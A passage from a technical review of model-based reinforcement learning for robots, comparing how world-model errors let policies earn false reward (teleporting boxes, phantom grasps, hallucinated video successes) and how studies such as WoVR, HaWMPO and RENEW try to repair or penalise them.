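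The policy earned reward in ways that are impossible in the real world. In one case, it moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box towards itself with an "invisible force".

Amigo and colleagues ran these exploiting policies on the real robot and recorded what happened. They then fine-tuned the original model on the play data and all the new data collected so far. They did this seven times, adding between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of data per round. The new data totaled 4.4 hours, about a fifth of the final dataset. In sample predictions, the box teleported or moved by itself before the repair but not after.

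They then tested the final policy and three alternatives on the real robot, with ten attempts each.

| Policy | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Trained in the repaired model | 8 |
| Trained to imitate 231 demonstrations | 7 |
| Trained in the repaired model with PPO | 1 |
| Trained in a smaller model | 0 |

The smaller model's predictions were less accurate, and they varied far too little given the size of their errors. Amigo and colleagues call the model "confidently wrong". An uncertainty penalty would have offered little protection against it.

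A repaired model can therefore support a policy that works on real hardware, though one more success than imitation in ten attempts is weak evidence that the policy is better. The experiment also doesn't show how much the repair contributed, because Amigo and colleagues give no success rate for policies trained before the repair. They also don't count the exploits that remained after each round. The need for seven rounds suggests that the first few weren't enough, but the same exploits may have survived or new ones may have replaced them.

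PPO succeeded only once, which shows that a repaired model doesn't guarantee a good policy. PPO may have exploited the remaining errors, but it also learned more slowly inside the model, and that alone could explain its failure on the robot.

Some exploits come from the learned reward rather than the predicted dynamics. In another of their tasks, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal. With short training episodes, PPO learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, because the reward network gave a small reward for doing so. Better predictions of how the cube moves wouldn't stop this.

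### Grasps that miss but still move the cube

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, tried the same kind of repair with a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a cube and move it to a goal. Their system, RP1, trains a network to improve plans. The world model predicts where a plan of 25 actions would lead, and a critic estimates how far that end state is from the goal. The network then revises the plan, and the process repeats eight times. The critic learns only from stored data, but the planning network trains through the world model and can learn to exploit the model's errors.

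Sommer and Schilling found model errors when they examined RP1's failures. With LeWorldModel, one of the two world models they tested, the gripper sometimes missed the cube, but the model predicted the cube would attach to the arm anyway. A better search can't fix this, because the model already predicts that the plan will succeed.

They therefore ran the trained planners in the simulator and collected 3,600 episodes. They mixed these equally with the original expert data, fine-tuned the world model on the mixture, and retrained the planner and its critic. They repeated the process once and reported the results from whichever round had the better validation score.

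| World model | Success before repair | Success after repair | Validation, round 1 | Validation, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 93.00% | 92.75% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 83.25% | 90.33% |

These success rates overstate how well the planners work, because an arm that does nothing succeeds 56% of the time. LeWorldModel's share of the possible improvement over doing nothing rose from 83.4% to 88.6%, and PLDM's rose from 66.6% to 84.8%.

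Sommer and Schilling write that one iteration recovers much of the performance lost to exploitation, but PLDM's reported gain came after two iterations. Its validation score after the first iteration was slightly below its original test score. The two scores come from different episodes, so the first iteration may have helped, but there is no sign that it did. For LeWorldModel, the second iteration gave no further gain, and the total improvement was three or four episodes in a test of 150.

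The false grasps became much rarer in LeWorldModel, although the paper gives no count. It also has no control trained on the same amount of ordinary new data, so the gain may come partly from having more data rather than from training on the planner's own failures. Sommer and Schilling acknowledge that the question of when exploitation recurs "remains open".

### Policies trained inside video models

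Many robot policies now map camera images and written instructions directly to movements. Researchers call these policies vision-language-action models and usually train them to imitate demonstrations. Some then improve them with reinforcement learning inside a video model, which predicts future camera frames from the robot's actions.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" in *WoVR* to mean a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes when the policy interacts with a learned video model. The video may show a successful grasp where the real gripper would miss, so the policy receives a reward for an action that would fail on the real robot.

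WoVR trains its policy with GRPO, a policy-gradient method. GRPO compares a group of imagined attempts at the same task and makes the actions in the better ones more likely, so it needs no critic. To limit hallucination, WoVR starts some rollouts near critical moments in recorded attempts, especially where the current policy has failed. This shortens the stretch the model has to predict, much like MBPO's branched rollouts. Once during training, after the policy has improved, Jiang and colleagues run it in the environment, refine the model on the new attempts and continue training.

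The WoVR experiments used LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, so the "real" attempts in this comparison came from a simulator. Each method could use 2,500 attempts for each group of ten tasks. The starting policy had been trained to imitate one demonstration per task.

| Method | Use of the 2,500 attempts | Average success | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | None | 40.5% | 13.8% |
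| GRPO without a model | Trains the policy directly | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| WMPO | Train a video model once | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| WoVR | 1,500 train the model, 1,000 refine it later | 69.5% | 35.8% |

Starting from a policy trained to imitate all the demonstrations, WoVR raised the success rate from 88.1% to 96.0%, and WMPO raised it to 92.4%. Jiang and colleagues also report gains on several real robots.

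WoVR made better use of the data than direct training, but GRPO without a model is a weak baseline when attempts are scarce, because it needs new attempts after learning from each batch. WoVR also differs from WMPO in its video model and its rollouts, so we can't tell from the table how much the later 1,000 attempts helped.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, reproduced WoVR without the later refinement and averaged 60.9% on three of the four task groups. Jiang and colleagues' full version had averaged 80.8% on the same groups, from almost the same starting point. But the teams' setups differed in other ways, and WMPO also scored 6.5 points lower in Chen and colleagues' tests, so the new data probably account for only some of the 20-point difference.

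*WoVR+* (2026) describes another system, World-VLA-Loop, that also alternates between improving the policy and refining the model. *WoVR+* argues that existing methods either ignore the model's reliability or deal with one source of error at a time.

### Discounting suspicious predictions

HaWMPO collects no new data during training and leaves the video model's errors in place. Instead, it trains a detector to give each predicted segment of eight frames a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues built the training scores by comparing predicted videos with what really happened, using measures of visual content, depth, motion and image quality. During policy training, the detector no longer needs the real outcome. The reward $R$ becomes

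$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

With the usual $\alpha$ of 0.3, a completely hallucinated success still gets a reward of 0.7, while a failed attempt gets 0. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If only one attempt out of eight succeeds and that success is false, this rescaling cancels the penalty, and the policy learns from the false success as strongly as it would without the penalty. If the group also contains one genuine success, the genuine one gets a weight of 1.96 and the false one 1.21, whereas without the penalty each would get 1.62. The penalty therefore favours reliable successes over doubtful ones, but it doesn't stop the policy from learning from false ones.

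Chen and colleagues tested the penalty on LIBERO by training the same system with and without the detector.

| Task group | Without detector | With detector, $\alpha = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% |

The detector clearly helped on only one group. A stronger penalty, with $\alpha = 1$, raised success on Goal to 66.2%, but using it would require knowing in advance which tasks need it.

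On a real G1 robot, the policy had to put a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand. It succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts with HaWMPO, 29 with WoVR and 27 before reinforcement learning. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The detector did well in a separate test. People judged 50 predicted segments and marked 18 as hallucinated. In a random pair of one hallucinated and one good segment, the detector scores the hallucinated one higher 94% of the time. A measure of image quality alone did so only 31% of the time, so a sharp picture does not indicate a correct prediction. However, the test segments followed recorded behaviour. A policy that trains against the detector may find hallucinations that the detector misses, just as a policy can exploit errors that every network in an ensemble shares.

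### Repairing a model from preferences

When collecting new experience would be dangerous or expensive, people might be able to correct the model by judging its predictions. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) trains a model on people's judgments of which of two imagined transitions is more realistic. They have to judge realism rather than success, because a person judging success in a maze might prefer a route that goes through a wall.

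If the model gives the two transitions probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$, the method takes the chance that a judge prefers the first to be

$$P(0 \succ 1) = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1}$$

and adjusts the model to make the judge's actual answers more likely. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.3 to being blocked by a wall and 0.6 to passing through it. The formula gives a judge only a one-in-three chance of choosing the blocked move. When the judge does choose it, training raises that move's probability relative to the other's.

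Most of RENEW's questions are about situations where the models in an ensemble make different predictions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared this with choosing situations uniformly, using 1,600 answers for mazes of four sizes. The table shows the share of transitions that the model predicted correctly.

| Model | 5×5 | 10×10 | 15×15 | 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 83.8% | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
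| Uniform questions | 89.7% | 93.2% | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| RENEW | 96.5% | 97.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

In the 10-by-10 maze, RENEW removed more than three quarters of the model's errors. But the judge was a program that knew the maze's true rules, and human answers would contain mistakes. The experiment also measured only the model's accuracy and didn't test whether a new policy trained in the repaired model would still exploit its errors. Because RENEW looks for disagreement between the models, it will tend to overlook errors they all share.

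Preferences also carry much less information than experience. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million preferences to learn a model from scratch as accurately as they could from 1,000 observed transitions.

A repair can also create errors elsewhere. In another of their tests, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, training a pretrained model on 100,000 answers to uniformly chosen questions raised its average error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. Neither version trained on the original data during the repair. The G1 team and Sommer and Schilling both kept the old data in the mixture, which helps protect what the model has already learned.

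### Small gaps and success without new data

Some agents seem to need no special repair. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes a planner similar to TD-MPC2's. It adjusts a few action sequences suggested by a policy to increase the return that the world model predicts, which looks like an easy way to exploit the model.

Spieler and Behnke checked for exploitation on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task in which the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. The predicted and actual returns differed very little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke suggest that short predictions limit the errors and that replanning at every step compensates for some of them.

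The test covers only one task, and the agent did poorly on it, with an average return of 147 out of a possible 1,000. Its predicted returns were also low, so it had found neither an exploit that the model rewards highly nor a good policy. The agent also collected a new real episode after every 100 training updates, so its model kept learning from its latest behaviour. We would therefore also expect a small gap between predicted and real returns if new data repair the model.

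Dreamer 4 is stronger evidence against the need for repair, because it learned without any new interaction. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes training the agent inside a 2-billion-parameter model that was itself trained on recordings of the video game Minecraft. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game from recorded data alone. It did much better than an earlier offline agent from OpenAI while using a hundredth of the data, and it beat agents that only imitated the recordings. If exploitation had been severe, practice inside the model should have made the policy worse than imitation.

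But a large world model doesn't prevent exploitation by itself. Amigo and colleagues based their G1 model on Dreamer 4's design and made it nearly as large, yet their policy made boxes teleport. Sixteen hours of play may have covered too little of what the robot could do. The G1 policy also started from scratch, so it had to search widely for anything that earned reward. WoVR and HaWMPO start from policies that already succeed on some attempts, and HaWMPO also penalises large departures from the starting policy. Such policies are less likely to try behaviour that the model predicts badly.

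### Which agents learn values from imagined data

In MBPO, model errors do much of their harm by making the critic's value estimates inaccurate, but several of these systems have no critic or train it on stored data.

| System | What learns from imagined data | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Amigo and colleagues' agent | Policy and critic | Real robots |
| RP1 | Planning network only | Simulation |
| WoVR | Policy (no critic) | Simulation and real robots |
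| HaWMPO | Policy (no critic) | Simulation and a real robot |
| Dream-MPC, as tested for exploitation | Policy and critic | Simulation |
| Dreamer 4 | Policy and critic, as in earlier Dreamer agents | Minecraft |

Most of Spieler and Behnke's other tests add their planner to a fully trained agent, so the tests involve no new learning from imagined data. RENEW trains only a world model.

RP1's false grasps and WoVR's false successes occurred even though no critic had learned from imagined data. Exploitation can therefore occur without corrupted value targets, which agrees with the early experiments by Ha and Schmidhuber and by Kurutach and colleagues. Of the systems deliberately repaired with new data, only the G1 agent trained a critic on the model's predictions. This makes it the closest to a Dyna-style agent, although its critic never learned directly from real transitions.

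MBPO retrains its model many more times than any of these systems. It does so every 250 real steps, or 400 times in a run of 100,000 steps, always with fresh data from its latest policies. It still failed on the standing humanoid, where its model predicted rewards near zero even when trained on a successful agent's experience. More data couldn't correct that error until Barkley and Fridovich-Keil changed the model's training targets.
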